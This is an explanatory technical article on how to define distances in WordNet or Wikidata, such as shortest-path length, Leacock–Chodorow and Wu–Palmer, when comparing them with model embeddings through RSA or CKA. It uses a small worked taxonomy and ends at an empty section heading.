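# Choosing a distance measure over a knowledge graph or taxonomy for comparison with embeddings

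## How embeddings are compared with a knowledge base

An embedding is a list of numbers that a machine-learning model uses to represent a word, a sentence or an image. A knowledge base is a curated store of concepts or entities and the relations between them. WordNet, for example, covers English words, and Wikidata covers people, places and many other kinds of entity. Researchers often study what a model has learned by checking whether items that are close together in its embeddings are also close together in a knowledge base.

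Embeddings are lists of numbers of equal length, so they can be treated as points in a space, and ordinary geometry gives the distance between them. A knowledge base stores links between concepts, such as "a dog is a kind of mammal", and these links have no length until a rule assigns one. Several rules are in common use, and they give different distances for the same pair of concepts.

Researchers use these comparisons to argue that one model's organisation of concepts is more human-like than another's. Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023), in *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, concluded that larger language models organise concepts more like Wikidata. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, concluded that adding images to a model's training does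 little to change its knowledge of categories. Researchers also use the comparisons to argue about whether and why a hierarchy of concepts appears inside a model, the subject of *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026).

### What each side holds

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) describes this table as a matrix with V rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and d columns, one for each coordinate. The two models it studies, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, have 50,688 rows each, of which about 28,000 stand for whole words or the beginnings of words. Training sets the numbers in the table, and nobody decides in advance what each coordinate will mean.

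The table gives only the starting vector for each word. Later layers recompute that vector using the surrounding words. In an example from *Picking BERT's Brain* (Lepori and McCoy, 2020), "charged" has one vector when a bull charges a man and another when a prosecutor does. The model also has an output table, the unembedding, which it uses to score candidates for the next token. One word therefore has many embeddings inside one model, and a study has to specify which one it uses.

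WordNet groups words into synsets, which are sets of synonyms that share one meaning. According to the Association for Computational Linguistics page *WordNet*, both conceptual and purely lexical relations link the synsets. The most important relation here is "is a kind of", which for nouns produces chains such as dog, canine, mammal, vertebrate, animal. Wikidata is much larger and more mixed. It launched in 2012 and has over 120 million structured items, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase*. A knowledge base is a knowledge graph when seen as nodes joined by edges of many relation types. The part with only "is a kind of" links is a taxonomy.

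### Why the coordinates cannot be matched

A node in WordNet has a parent, perhaps some children, and a list of synonyms. It has no numerical entries, so the node for "dog" can't be compared entry by entry with an embedding of "dog".

Comparing embeddings with a knowledge base entry by entry would fail even if both consisted of vectors. The vectors may differ in length. Lepori and McCoy compared 768-number embeddings from the language model BERT with vectors of 600 numbers, and the Wikidata vectors that Christiansen and colleagues used had 200 or 512. Equal lengths would not help much, because two representations can differ in every entry and still be equivalent, for instance when one is a rotation of the other, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Swapping the third and ninth coordinates of every embedding in a model would make each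 vector look different but leave every distance between words the same.

Neuroscientists faced this difficulty earlier, when they tried to relate the units of a computational model to the channels of a brain recording. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed making a table of dissimilarities between stimuli for each system and comparing the tables, instead of looking for a correspondence between units. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) took the same approach to neural networks, measuring the similarity of every pair of examples within each representation and then comparing the two sets of similarities.

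An alternative is to learn a map from one space to the other. Christiansen and colleagues also did this, fitting the map on 80% of a 20,000-word vocabulary and checking how often it landed near the right Wikidata vector for the remaining 4,000 words. But a flexible map needs many items. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a similarity measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations gives the same result for all representations with at least as many independent coordinates as items, and it is common to have a hundred concepts with several hundred coordinates each. Even with a learned map, distances in the graph must be defined before the map can recover them. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry* cites work in which linear transformations of a language model's activations recover such predefined distances in WordNet's "is a kind of" graph.

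### The procedure

The researcher begins with a list of items that appear in both the embeddings and the knowledge base. A list of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 concepts and almost 200 million for 20,000 words, so researchers often use samples. Qin and colleagues drew 100 subsets of 100 concepts each from a large WordNet noun hierarchy and averaged over them. In one of their comparisons, Papadimitriou and Prince cut 21,500 words down to 3,000, repeated the run five times, and found that the choice of sample made little difference.

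The next step is to compute the distance between the embeddings of every pair of items. The results go into a dissimilarity matrix, a table with one number for each pair, larger when the two items are less alike. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the basic form of this table as square and symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself. The distance may be Euclidean (straight-line distance), one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, or one minus their correlation.

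The researcher then fills in a second table for the same items in the same order, this time from the knowledge base. This is the reference matrix. (The word "reference" is a trap in this literature. Lepori and McCoy call the embeddings under study the "reference model", and the matrix that expresses an outside hypothesis belongs to a "hypothesis model".)

What remains is to compare the two tables. Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, takes the entries on one side of the diagonal, writes them out as a list, does the same for the other table, and correlates the lists. With D for the embedding matrix, R for the reference matrix and v for the operation of writing out a triangle as a list,

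$$\mathrm{RSA}(D,R)=\rho\big(v(D),\,v(R)\big).$$

Here ρ is usually Spearman's correlation, which replaces every value by its rank before correlating. A score of 1 means that both tables put the pairs in the same order, from most to least alike. Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations because they see no general reason to expect a linear relation between the two sets of dissimilarities. That argument seems at least as strong for a knowledge base, because nobody knows how much embedding distance one WordNet link should correspond to.

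Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, works on similarities instead of dissimilarities. Let S be the table of similarities between embeddings (in the standard version, the dot product of each pair of vectors) and T the table of similarities from the knowledge base. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(S,T)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(SHTH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(SHSH)\;\mathrm{tr}(THTH)}},\qquad H=I-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T}.$$

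Multiplying a table by the matrix H on both sides centres it, so that every row and every column averages zero. The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two centred tables, and the denominator rescales this sum so that a table compared with itself scores 1. Rotating all the embeddings, or scaling them all by the same factor, does not change the result. Unlike RSA with Spearman's correlation, CKA depends on the sizes of the entries as well as their order. It also assumes that both tables behave like tables of dot products, which is not always true of scores from a knowledge base.

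A score from representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't mean much alone. Lepori and McCoy tested whether BERT's vector for a verb reflects the verb's subject, and found an RSA score of 0.524 on one set of sentences. A control that replaced the subject with a random noun absent from the sentence still scored 0.440, because both the original hypothesis and the control included the verb itself. They therefore drew conclusions only from differences between scores.

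### Five concepts and two rules

A small invented taxonomy illustrates the problem. The numbers in brackets show how many times each word occurs in an imaginary corpus of 200 words. Some distance measures use these counts and others ignore them.

```
entity
├── organism
│   └── animal
│       ├── mammal
│       │   ├── dog (40)
│       │   └── cat (30)
│       └── bird
│           └── owl (2)
└── artefact
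    ├── chair (28)
    └── car (100)
```

The five concepts at the ends of the branches form ten pairs. Suppose a model gives each concept an embedding of two numbers: dog (1, 1), cat (2, 1), owl (1, 3), chair (7, 1) and car (7, 4). The table below lists each pair's Euclidean distance and lowest common subsumer, which is the most specific ancestor the two concepts share. The last two columns give reference distances under two deliberately crude rules. The same-branch rule sets the distance to 0 if both concepts are organisms or both are artefacts, and to 1 otherwise. The same-parent rule sets it to 0 if the two concepts have the same parent, and to 1 otherwise.

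| Pair | Lowest common subsumer | Embedding distance | Same-branch rule | Same-parent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | mammal | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| dog–owl | animal | 2.00 | 0 | 1 |
| cat–owl | animal | 2.24 | 0 | 1 |
| chair–car | artefact | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| cat–chair | entity | 5.00 | 1 | 1 |
| cat–car | entity | 5.83 | 1 | 1 |
| dog–chair | entity | 6.00 | 1 | 1 |
| owl–car | entity | 6.08 | 1 | 1 |
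| owl–chair | entity | 6.32 | 1 | 1 |
| dog–car | entity | 6.71 | 1 | 1 |

With the same model and taxonomy, the embedding distances have a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the same-branch rule and 0.52 with the same-parent rule. The highest possible correlations are 0.85 and 0.70, because each rule gives only two values while the ten embedding distances are all different.

The taxonomy does not determine which column is right. It shows that dog and cat share a parent, as do chair and car, but not whether the two pairs are equally close or whether a dog is nearer to an owl than a chair is to a car. The researcher has to choose the rule that turns the taxonomy's edges into distances. Serious rules make finer distinctions than these two, but researchers who use them have to answer the same questions.

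### Three separate choices

Any score comparing embeddings with a knowledge base depends on three choices: the distance rule for the knowledge base, the distance between embeddings, and the statistic that compares the two resulting tables. These choices are easy to confuse, partly because the usual vocabulary has only two terms. Klabunde and colleagues, writing about comparisons between neural networks, distinguish an "inner" similarity function, which works within each space, from an "outer" one, which compares the results. When both sides are networks, the same inner function can serve for both. A knowledge base has no vectors for that function to use, so the inner function must be chosen separately for the knowledge base and the embeddings.

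Published studies differ in how they compare embeddings, how they measure distance in the knowledge base, and how they compare the two resulting tables. Qin and colleagues used cosine similarity between transformed unembedding vectors, a similarity based on path lengths in WordNet, and Spearman's correlation to compare the tables. Christiansen and colleagues represented Wikidata entities as vectors learned from the graph's edges, used Euclidean distance for both the embeddings and these vectors, and compared the tables by cosine. Papadimitriou and Prince compared embeddings by Spearman's correlation and the tables by Kendall's, a different rank statistic. One of their reference tables gave two words a distance of 0 if they shared a part of speech and 1 if they did not. Saying that a study "used cosine" could therefore mean that it used cosine to compare embeddings or to compare tables.

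Each choice can change the score. In the five-concept example, the same-branch rule gave a correlation of 0.85 with Euclidean distance between the embeddings. With cosine distance instead, cat and car become the closest pair, because their vectors point in nearly the same direction, and the correlation drops to −0.11. The example exaggerates the effect because its embeddings have only two coordinates. Papadimitriou and Prince repeated their semantic comparisons with Euclidean and cosine distance and got nearly identical results, so this choice can make little difference on real embeddings, and it is easy to check.

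Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub> is the number of pairs of entries that both lists order the same way, minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. It gives 0.53 on the same lists for which Spearman's correlation gives 0.85. Nili and colleagues recommend τ<sub>A</sub> when some of the competing tables contain many ties, because Spearman's correlation is more likely to favour a simplified table over the true one. Taxonomies produce many ties; for example, six of the ten pairs above meet only at the root.

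Unlike both of these, changing the rule for the knowledge base changes what the model has to match. Under the same-branch rule, an embedding matches as well as possible if it separates living things from artefacts. Under the same-parent rule, it would also have to put the owl about as far from the dog as the car is.

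## From knowledge base to graph: senses, edge types and multiple parents

Before measuring distances in a knowledge base, the researcher has to turn it into a graph by deciding which node each word stands for and which links count as edges. The five-concept taxonomy did not require these decisions because each word had one meaning, each node had one parent, and all the links were of the same type. In a real knowledge base, both decisions affect the reference matrix, as does the later choice of measure.

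### Which node a word stands for

A word with several meanings has several nodes in WordNet, and the researcher has to choose among them. WordNet's statistics page, *wnstats* (2006), gives an average of 1.24 senses per noun, and 2.79 among nouns with more than one. These figures imply that only about 13% of the nouns are ambiguous. But WordNet includes many rare words, and Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* that most words in use have several senses.

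The simplest solution is to take each word's most frequent sense, which WordNet normally lists first, and this is hard to beat in running text. In *Learning Graph Embeddings from WordNet-based Similarity Measures*, Kutuzov, Dorgham and colleagues (2018) used several WordNet measures to pick the senses of nouns in sentences, and none did better than always picking the most frequent one. *A study of concept similarity in Wikidata* describes a similar shortcut for names that match several Wikidata items, which is to take the item with the lowest identification number, because editors tended to add popular items early. Such rules go wrong when the item list has a theme, such as computer parts, where "mouse" means the device rather than the animal.

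Hand annotation avoids this, but the work grows with the vocabulary. Qin and colleagues annotated the WordNet senses of 1,216 nouns, which is feasible, but annotating a vocabulary of 20,000 words would be a project in itself.

Some researchers leave out ambiguous words instead. According to Cao and colleagues, an early test of whether BERT represents "is a kind of" relations used only words with a single sense, and a later study that predicted WordNet path distances from BERT's vectors did not report whether its words were ambiguous. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* uses a less strict filter. It scores each word by the share of its recorded uses that belong to a given synset, represents the synset by its highest-scoring word, and drops synsets where no word clearly scores highest. This reduced 17,566 words to 11,735 word-synset pairs. A word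 with a rare second meaning can pass this filter, which seems reasonable because its embedding probably reflects mostly the common meaning.

The remaining option is to try every combination of senses for a pair of words and keep the one the measure scores as most similar. Kutuzov and colleagues did this for 666 pairs of nouns with human similarity ratings. For "atom" and "carbon", the best-scoring sense of "atom" under the Jiang–Conrath measure, which uses word frequencies as well as the taxonomy, was the one glossed as "a tiny piece of anything". Under path2vec, their method for learning vectors that reproduce a WordNet measure, it was the chemical sense, even though the vectors had been trained on Jiang–Conrath scores. So the node that stands for "atom" depends on the measure, and two reference matrices built this way may differ because they use different nodes for the same word.

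The method of choosing senses can reverse the ranking of two measures. Kutuzov and colleagues also tested DeepWalk, which learns vectors from random walks over the graph. With senses chosen by WordNet's shortest-path measure, DeepWalk's similarities had a correlation of 0.468 with the human ratings, below the shortest-path measure's 0.513. With senses chosen by DeepWalk's own vectors, its correlation rose to 0.533.

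The rule also causes a problem for anyone who needs a whole distance matrix. It picks senses pair by pair, so one word can stand for different nodes in different cells of the same row. Suppose we add the word "crane" to the example taxonomy, once under bird and once under artefact. Counting edges, the crane is 2 from the owl and 2 from the car, yet the owl and the car are 6 apart (four edges up from the owl through bird, animal and organism to entity, then two down through artefact to the car). No three points in any space can have those distances, so no embedding could match them exactly. Fixing one node per word in advance removes the problem and also ensures that switching measures doesn't change which senses are compared.

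### "Is a kind of" or every relation

The choice of edge types determines whether the reference matrix measures semantic similarity or semantic relatedness. Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, follow a common usage in which similarity is based only on "is a kind of" links, while relatedness may use links of any type. For example, a car and a road are closely related but not similar.

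Suppose the example taxonomy also has a road as another child of artefact. With only "is a kind of" edges, the car is two edges from the road and two from the chair. Adding a "travels on" edge from the car to the road puts them one edge apart, closer than the dog and the cat.

WordNet has relatively few of these other links. In *Exploiting Non-Taxonomic Relations for Measuring Semantic Similarity and Relatedness in WordNet*, AlMousa, Benlamri and Khoury (2020) counted about 84,000 links from a noun synset to a more general one in WordNet 3.1 and about 22,000 part–whole links, so including the latter adds roughly a quarter more edges. They favour using every relation, partly because the human ratings used as benchmarks mix similarity with relatedness. Raters for WordSim-353, a popular benchmark, were instructed to treat opposites as similar. Yet of the 342 WordSim pairs they could use, only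 35 had a connecting path made entirely of links other than "is a kind of". For most pairs, then, the extra edges can only shorten a path that still runs partly through the taxonomy.

Those shortcuts are hard to interpret. *Semantic Measures for the Comparison of Units of Language, Concepts or Instances* (2013), a survey of the field, notes that a shortest path over all relations treats a route through several kinds of link as equal to a purely taxonomic route of the same length. Some measures therefore penalise mixed routes, which requires choosing the size of the penalty.

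Text-based embeddings probably capture both similarity and relatedness. *User-friendly Comparison of Similarity Algorithms on Wikidata* (2021) reports that BERT gave high similarities to both similar and merely related pairs, whereas a measure based on shared classes scored the merely related pairs lower. A model that puts "car" near "road" will therefore score lower against an "is a kind of" matrix, but may score higher against a matrix built from all relations. For claims about a model's knowledge of categories, "is a kind of" edges alone seem right, because using all relations also gives credit for associations like the one between cars and roads.

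### Concepts with several parents

Even the "is a kind of" links do not form a tree. The manual page *Sample usage for wordnet* shows that "dog" has two parents, canine and domestic animal. Hristov (2025) counts 1,421 noun synsets with more than one parent in WordNet 3.0, or 1.7% of 82,115. The effect is wider than this figure suggests because everything below such a synset inherits its several routes upward, so cutting a link above "dog" also affects "corgi" and "dalmatian". Koeva and Hristov (2023), in *Resolving Multiple Hyperonymy*, argue that multiple parents stand for distinct relations, such as function, origin and form. If so, cutting a link to a parent may discard a kind of fact that the remaining links do not record.

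One option is to keep the graph as it is, as *Hierarchical Retrieval* (2025) does. It defines the distance between two synsets as the shortest path between them through any of their parents. This works for path lengths, but a concept with two routes to the root can have two depths, and some measures need a single depth.

The other option is to cut the graph down to a tree, but published rules differ on which parent to keep. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry* keeps the parent that gives the concept the greatest depth, and breaks ties alphabetically. Brust and Denzler remove the links to the ancestors with the fewest successors, which leaves the parent with the most concepts beneath it. The first rule tends to preserve long, finely divided branches, while the second tends to preserve large categories.

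Adding a node "working animal" to the example taxonomy shows the difference. The node sits under animal, beside mammal and bird, and its children are honeybee, silkworm and dog. Dog now has two parents at the same depth, mammal and working animal.

| Treatment | Dog's parent | Dog–cat distance | Dog–owl distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the graph | both | 2 | 4 |
| Greatest depth, ties alphabetical | mammal | 2 | 4 |
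| Most successors | working animal | 4 | 4 |

Under the successor rule, the dog is as far from the cat as from the owl, because mammal has two children and working animal has three. The depth rule keeps the dog under mammal with the cat only because "mammal" comes before "working animal" alphabetically. If the new node were called "helper", the rule would place the dog under it instead.

After cutting links in the graph, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry* contracts it by removing synsets that are ineligible for the comparison and attaching the concepts below them to their nearest eligible ancestor. Contraction can shorten the path between two concepts but never lengthen it, which is the reverse of the effect of cutting links. In the original example, removing "mammal" and "bird" would leave dog, cat and owl directly under animal, each two edges from the others, and the matrix would no longer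 show that dog and cat are closer to each other than to owl.

Eligibility here depends partly on the model under study. A synset is eligible only if it has a word that is a single token in the vocabulary of Gemma, Google's language model. The same procedure can therefore give a different distance between two concepts when applied to a model with a different vocabulary. A comparison of several models should use one list of eligible concepts for all of them.

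Some results are robust to these choices. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry* measured how often words at each distance occur together, and the average fell roughly exponentially with distance in both the original graph and the contracted tree. This suggests that the trend survives contraction, but an average over thousands of pairs can stay the same while many individual entries of the matrix change.

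### The top of the hierarchy

Very general concepts also cause problems. When building a set of questions to test models, Qin and colleagues rejected by hand the ancestors they considered too abstract, including "entity", "material" and "conveyance". They dropped 315 of their 1,216 nouns because of these rejections and some odd WordNet classifications (a bubble, for instance, is a kind of ball), leaving 901 chains of ancestors. They pruned only the question set, and compared the models' embeddings with a larger WordNet hierarchy.

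Such pruning would affect some distances in a reference matrix more than others. Removing a node in the middle and joining its children to its parent shortens the paths through it by about one edge. Removing the root, "entity", would leave six pairs in the five-concept example with no path at all, because they meet only there.

Some hierarchies have several roots from the start, so some pairs of nodes have no path between them. *Roget's Thesaurus as a Lexical Resource for Natural Language Processing* (2012) lists nine top nodes for the nouns of WordNet 1.7.1. *Text Classification Using Association Rules, Dependency Pruning and Hyperonymization* (2014) describes a version of WordNet in which every noun leads up to "entity", but the verbs still have about 550 different roots. The usual fix is to add an artificial root above all the real ones, which gives every pair a path.

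An artificial root connects verbs from separate hierarchies but adds no information about how they are related. The distance between two such verbs is the sum of their depths below the root. Any two of the 550 top verbs are then two edges apart, the same as two children of one parent. About 150,000 pairs therefore look like siblings only because WordNet has nothing above them. The researcher could instead leave out pairs from separate hierarchies, or give them all one large distance. Adding other relations may also help. *Polish and English wordnets* (2014) found that "is a kind of" links alone leave many isolated clusters, and expected that all the relations together would merge them into one.

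### Hubs

In Wikidata, the more common problem is that items are too close together. Most items have few links, but a handful of hubs have an enormous number, and shortest paths run through these hubs whenever that shortens the route. In the subset that *A study of concept similarity in Wikidata* used, the median item had 3 links and the mean was 8.5, with a standard deviation of 2,285.

In *WiSP*, the shortest path Tartari and Hogan found between the footballer Lionel Messi and the basketball player Stephen Curry has two steps, because both are instances of "human". Four people rated how well this path explained the connection on a scale from 1 to 7, and gave it an average of 1.25, the lowest of any path with more than one rating. The same two steps would connect any two people in Wikidata. If every item on a researcher's list is a person, no shortest-path distance over all of Wikidata's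 relations can exceed 2, and the reference matrix consists almost entirely of ties.

Hubs also hide more informative connections. The films *Blade Runner* and *Top Gun* are two steps apart through "film", and also two through "United States of America". The route through their directors, the brothers Ridley and Tony Scott, takes three steps, so it doesn't affect the shortest-path distance.

Tartari and Hogan penalized paths for passing through hubs. When the penalty depended only on how central a path's nodes were, just 4% or 5% of the paths for 100 random pairs matched the plain shortest ones, and some ran to more than 20 steps. Adding a fixed penalty per step kept paths short and raised the overlap to between 32% and 37%. These figures somewhat understate the agreement because the program returned one path per pair even when several tied. Ten students rated the plain shortest paths lowest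 on average, but they agreed only slightly with one another, and they were judging whether a path was interesting rather than whether two entities were close.

Restricting the edges to class membership does not solve the problem for people, because Wikidata generally records a person only as an instance of "human". *A study of concept similarity in Wikidata* therefore also used the links for occupation and position held when counting the instances of each class, since these distinguish a footballer from an abbess.

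## Shortest-path length and the Wu–Palmer correction for depth

The simplest distance between two concepts is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. Rada, Mili and Bicknell proposed it in 1989 and applied it to MeSH, a hierarchy of medical terms for indexing journal articles. They reported that these distances correlated significantly with people's judgements of distance. The measure requires no corpus or parameters. It is also a distance in the mathematical sense: every concept is at distance 0 from itself, the order of the two concepts does not matter, and a detour through a third concept is never shorter.

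In a tree, the shortest path climbs from one concept to the lowest common subsumer and then descends to the other. *Semantic Measures for the Comparison of Units of Language, Concepts or Instances* notes that it contains no other common ancestor. The path length therefore follows from three depths, where depth is the number of nodes from the root down to a concept, the root itself has depth 1, and s is the subsumer of a and b:

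$$d(a,b)=\mathrm{depth}(a)+\mathrm{depth}(b)-2\,\mathrm{depth}(s).$$

In the example taxonomy, dog and cat have depth 5 and mammal has depth 4, so the dog–cat distance is 5 + 5 − 2 × 4 = 2. Chair and car are also 2 apart, dog and owl are 4 apart, and every animal is 6 from every artefact.

When concepts have several parents, more than one path may connect two of them. *Semantic Similarity Measures Applied to an Ontology* (2014) mentions that some methods average the lengths of all the paths instead of taking the shortest. Adding a link to the taxonomy can't lengthen the shortest path, but it can raise the average if it creates a long path.

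### Rescaling the path length

Software often reports a similarity instead of a distance, so that a larger number means a closer pair. (The literature calls all such functions "semantic measures", but Harispe, Ranwez and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology analysis*, point out that the word does not have its strict mathematical meaning here.) One common formula, which Chandrasekaran and Mago (2020), in *Evolution of Semantic Similarity*, give in their survey, is 1/(1 + d). Another is due to Leacock and Chodorow:

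$$\mathrm{sim}_{LC}(a,b)=-\log\frac{d(a,b)}{2D},$$

where D is the maximum depth of the taxonomy. This formula gives an infinite similarity when d is 0, so Leacock and Chodorow added a special case for exact synonyms. The table below applies both formulas to the example, with D = 5 and natural logarithms.

| Pair | Path length d | 1/(1 + d) | Leacock–Chodorow |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 2 | 0.33 | 1.61 |
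| chair–car | 2 | 0.33 | 1.61 |
| dog–owl, cat–owl | 4 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| each animal–artefact pair | 6 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

Both formulas always decrease as d increases, so changing the sign of the similarities to turn them back into dissimilarities makes all three columns rank the ten pairs identically, including ties. Each column has a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the embedding distances between the five concepts. Pearson's correlation, which depends on the values and not just their order, is 0.88 for the plain path length, 0.83 for Leacock–Chodorow and 0.79 for 1/(1 + d).

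The choice among these formulas therefore doesn't affect the results of RSA with a rank correlation. Qin and colleagues compared a path-based similarity with embeddings using Spearman's correlation, so they would have got the same results with any of the formulas. The choice does matter with Pearson's correlation or CKA.

This matters when reading reports that one formula beats another. *A density compensation-based path computing model for measuring semantic similarity* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared several WordNet measures with human similarity ratings, using Pearson's correlation. Plain path length scored 0.64 and Leacock–Chodorow 0.80 on a standard set of 30 noun pairs, and 0.74 and 0.85 on a set of 65 pairs. Leacock–Chodorow scored higher because its logarithm made the relation to the ratings closer to linear, without changing which pairs count as closer. *Evaluation of Taxonomic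 and Neural Embedding Methods for Calculating Semantic Similarity* (Yang and Yin, 2022) used Spearman's correlation, which compares only rankings, on 666 noun pairs, and both measures scored 0.58.

The two scores differ slightly on some of Yang and Yin's subsets, such as rare verbs, where they are 0.49 and 0.47. The formulas cannot produce this gap, so the two programs presumably handled some pairs differently.

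The equivalence has two exceptions. If a list mixes nouns and verbs and the software uses a different D for each hierarchy, the Leacock–Chodorow scores of noun pairs and verb pairs are on different scales. And if the researcher averages scores before ranking them, say over several senses of a word, different formulas can rank the averages differently.

### Edges of unequal length

Counting edges treats every link as a step of the same size. Resnik, in *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (1995), showed how wrong this can be with two WordNet links that each add 1 to the length of a path. The link from "rabbit ears" to its parent category, television antenna, is a very small step in meaning, while the link from phytoplankton to its parent, living thing, is a very large one.

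The number of edges between two concepts depends partly on how finely the editors divided that part of the hierarchy. If an editor inserts "canine" between mammal and dog in the example taxonomy, and "feline" between mammal and cat, the dog–cat distance rises from 2 to 4. The dog is then twice as far from the cat as the chair is from the car, although only the level of detail has changed.

Real pairs show such distortions. The scores that Zhu, Li and colleagues list for the 30 noun pairs imply that "monk" and "slave" are four edges apart in WordNet, while "furnace" and "stove" are nine apart. Yet people rated monk and slave 0.14 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, and furnace and stove 0.78. Monk and slave are close in WordNet because both lie a little below "person", a node with a great many children.

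The Leacock–Chodorow logarithm doesn't solve this problem, because it gives every two-edge path in the taxonomy the same score, whether the path joins two plants or two very abstract concepts. *Semantic Measures for the Comparison of Units of Language, Concepts or Instances* describes the logarithm as a way to simulate edges of unequal weight, and it does make each additional edge on a path count for less, so that going from two edges to four changes the score as much as going from four to eight.

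A more direct fix is to adjust path lengths for local density, the number of children a node has. Researchers disagree about whether higher density should shorten or lengthen paths. Jiang and Conrath, in *Semantic Similarity Based on Corpus Statistics and Lexical Taxonomy* (1997), observed that a single node in WordNet's plant section can have several hundred children. Following earlier work, they argued that nodes in dense regions are closer together because a fixed amount of meaning is split among more children. Zhu, Li and colleagues assumed the opposite and lengthened paths through dense regions.

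Their correction lowered the Wu–Palmer similarity (defined below) of monk and slave from 0.75 to 0.35, and raised the measure's correlation with the ratings of the 30 pairs from 0.75 to 0.86. It also lowered the score for furnace and stove, which was already too low, from 0.47 to 0.29. The overall gain is weaker evidence for the correction than it seems, because they chose the correction's strength using the same two sets of ratings on which they reported the results.

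### The Wu–Palmer formula

The most popular correction uses depth instead of density. Its premise is that concepts near the bottom of a taxonomy are more specific, so an edge there represents a smaller difference in meaning than an edge near the top. In *Improving Correlation with Human Judgments by Integrating Semantic Similarity with Second-Order Vectors*, McInnes and Pedersen (2016) justify the correction by pointing out that the path between two very general concepts can be the same length as the path between two very specific ones.

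The formula comes from research on machine translation. Wu and Palmer, in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection* (1994), wanted a program to choose a Chinese verb for an English one such as "break", which has dozens of translations depending on what breaks and how. When no Chinese verb matched the English meaning exactly, the program looked for the nearest concept that had one. They defined the similarity of two concepts as

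$$\mathrm{sim}_{WP}(a,b)=\frac{2N_3}{N_1+N_2+2N_3},$$

where N<sub>1</sub> and N<sub>2</sub> are the lengths of the paths from a and b up to their lowest common subsumer s, and N<sub>3</sub> is the length of the path from s up to the root. Most later work writes the formula in terms of depth:

$$\mathrm{sim}_{WP}(a,b)=\frac{2\,\mathrm{depth}(s)}{\mathrm{depth}(a)+\mathrm{depth}(b)}.$$

The connection with path length becomes clear after substituting the expression for d given earlier, as Yang and Yin do:

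$$\mathrm{sim}_{WP}(a,b)=1-\frac{d(a,b)}{\mathrm{depth}(a)+\mathrm{depth}(b)}.$$

The Wu–Palmer dissimilarity is the path length divided by the sum of the two depths. In the example, the similarity is 8/10 = 0.80 for dog and cat, 4/6 = 0.67 for chair and car, 6/10 = 0.60 for dog and owl, and 2/8 = 0.25 for any animal and any artefact.

Unlike the rescalings, the Wu–Palmer correction changes the order of the pairs. Dog–cat and chair–car have the same path length, but the formula divides it by 10 for the animals and by 6 for the artefacts, so dog and cat end up closer together. This agrees with intuition, since two mammals seem more alike than two artefacts chosen at random. The Spearman correlation with the example embeddings rises only from 0.83 to 0.84 because the correction breaks just one tie among the ten pairs.

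The correction works only if depth measures specificity. In the example, dog is deeper than chair because the taxonomy has levels for animals and mammals but none for furniture or vehicles. Adding those two levels would move chair and car down without making them any more specific.

Wu–Palmer is in one respect more sensitive to such decisions than path length, because it depends on every level up to the root, while path length depends only on the levels between the two concepts and their subsumer. Inserting a level "vertebrate" between animal and its two children, mammal and bird, leaves the dog–cat path at 2 edges, since the path never goes above mammal, but raises the Wu–Palmer similarity from 0.80 to 10/12 = 0.83. Inserting "canine" and "feline" below mammal instead lowers the similarity from 0.80 to 8/12 = 0.67, the same as for chair and car.

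Human ratings provide little evidence that the correction helps. In Yang and Yin's comparison, Wu–Palmer had a Spearman correlation of 0.57 with the ratings of 666 noun pairs, against 0.58 for path length. On 3,000 verb pairs it scored 0.45 against 0.44. McInnes and Pedersen tested both measures on medical terms. On 401 pairs rated for similarity, path length scored 0.52 and Wu–Palmer 0.50. Wu–Palmer did better on 30 pairs that medical coders had rated for relatedness (0.51 against 0.45), but a gap of that size means little with so few pairs. Zhu, Li and colleagues reported higher Pearson correlations for Wu–Palmer (0.75 and 0.79 on two sets) than for plain path length (0.64 and 0.74), but Leacock–Chodorow, which ignores depth, scored higher than Wu–Palmer on both sets.

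Jiang and Conrath mention a possible reason, citing an earlier finding that scaling by depth does not adjust path lengths well across WordNet as a whole, partly because concepts in the upper sections still come out too similar.

Wu and Palmer's results don't show whether their measure gives good similarities for distant concepts, which account for most entries in a reference matrix. Their program chose the right Chinese verb for 99.45% of one set of test sentences with concrete objects, after they added the missing words to its hierarchy. A program can succeed at this if the nearest concept is usually the right one, even if the similarities of more distant concepts are poor.

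Wu and Palmer also meant the formula to be used within one "conceptual domain" at a time, such as motion or change of state. To compare two verbs, they took a weighted sum of the similarities in each domain, because they thought verb meanings too varied to fit in one hierarchy. WordNet does put verbs in hierarchies, and researchers now apply the formula to them directly. *Neural Semantic Parsing with Extremely Rich Symbolic Meaning Representations* (2024) uses Wu–Palmer because it is easy to implement, but warns that it is inaccurate in WordNet for words other than nouns, which includes the verbs it was designed for.

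### Differences between implementations

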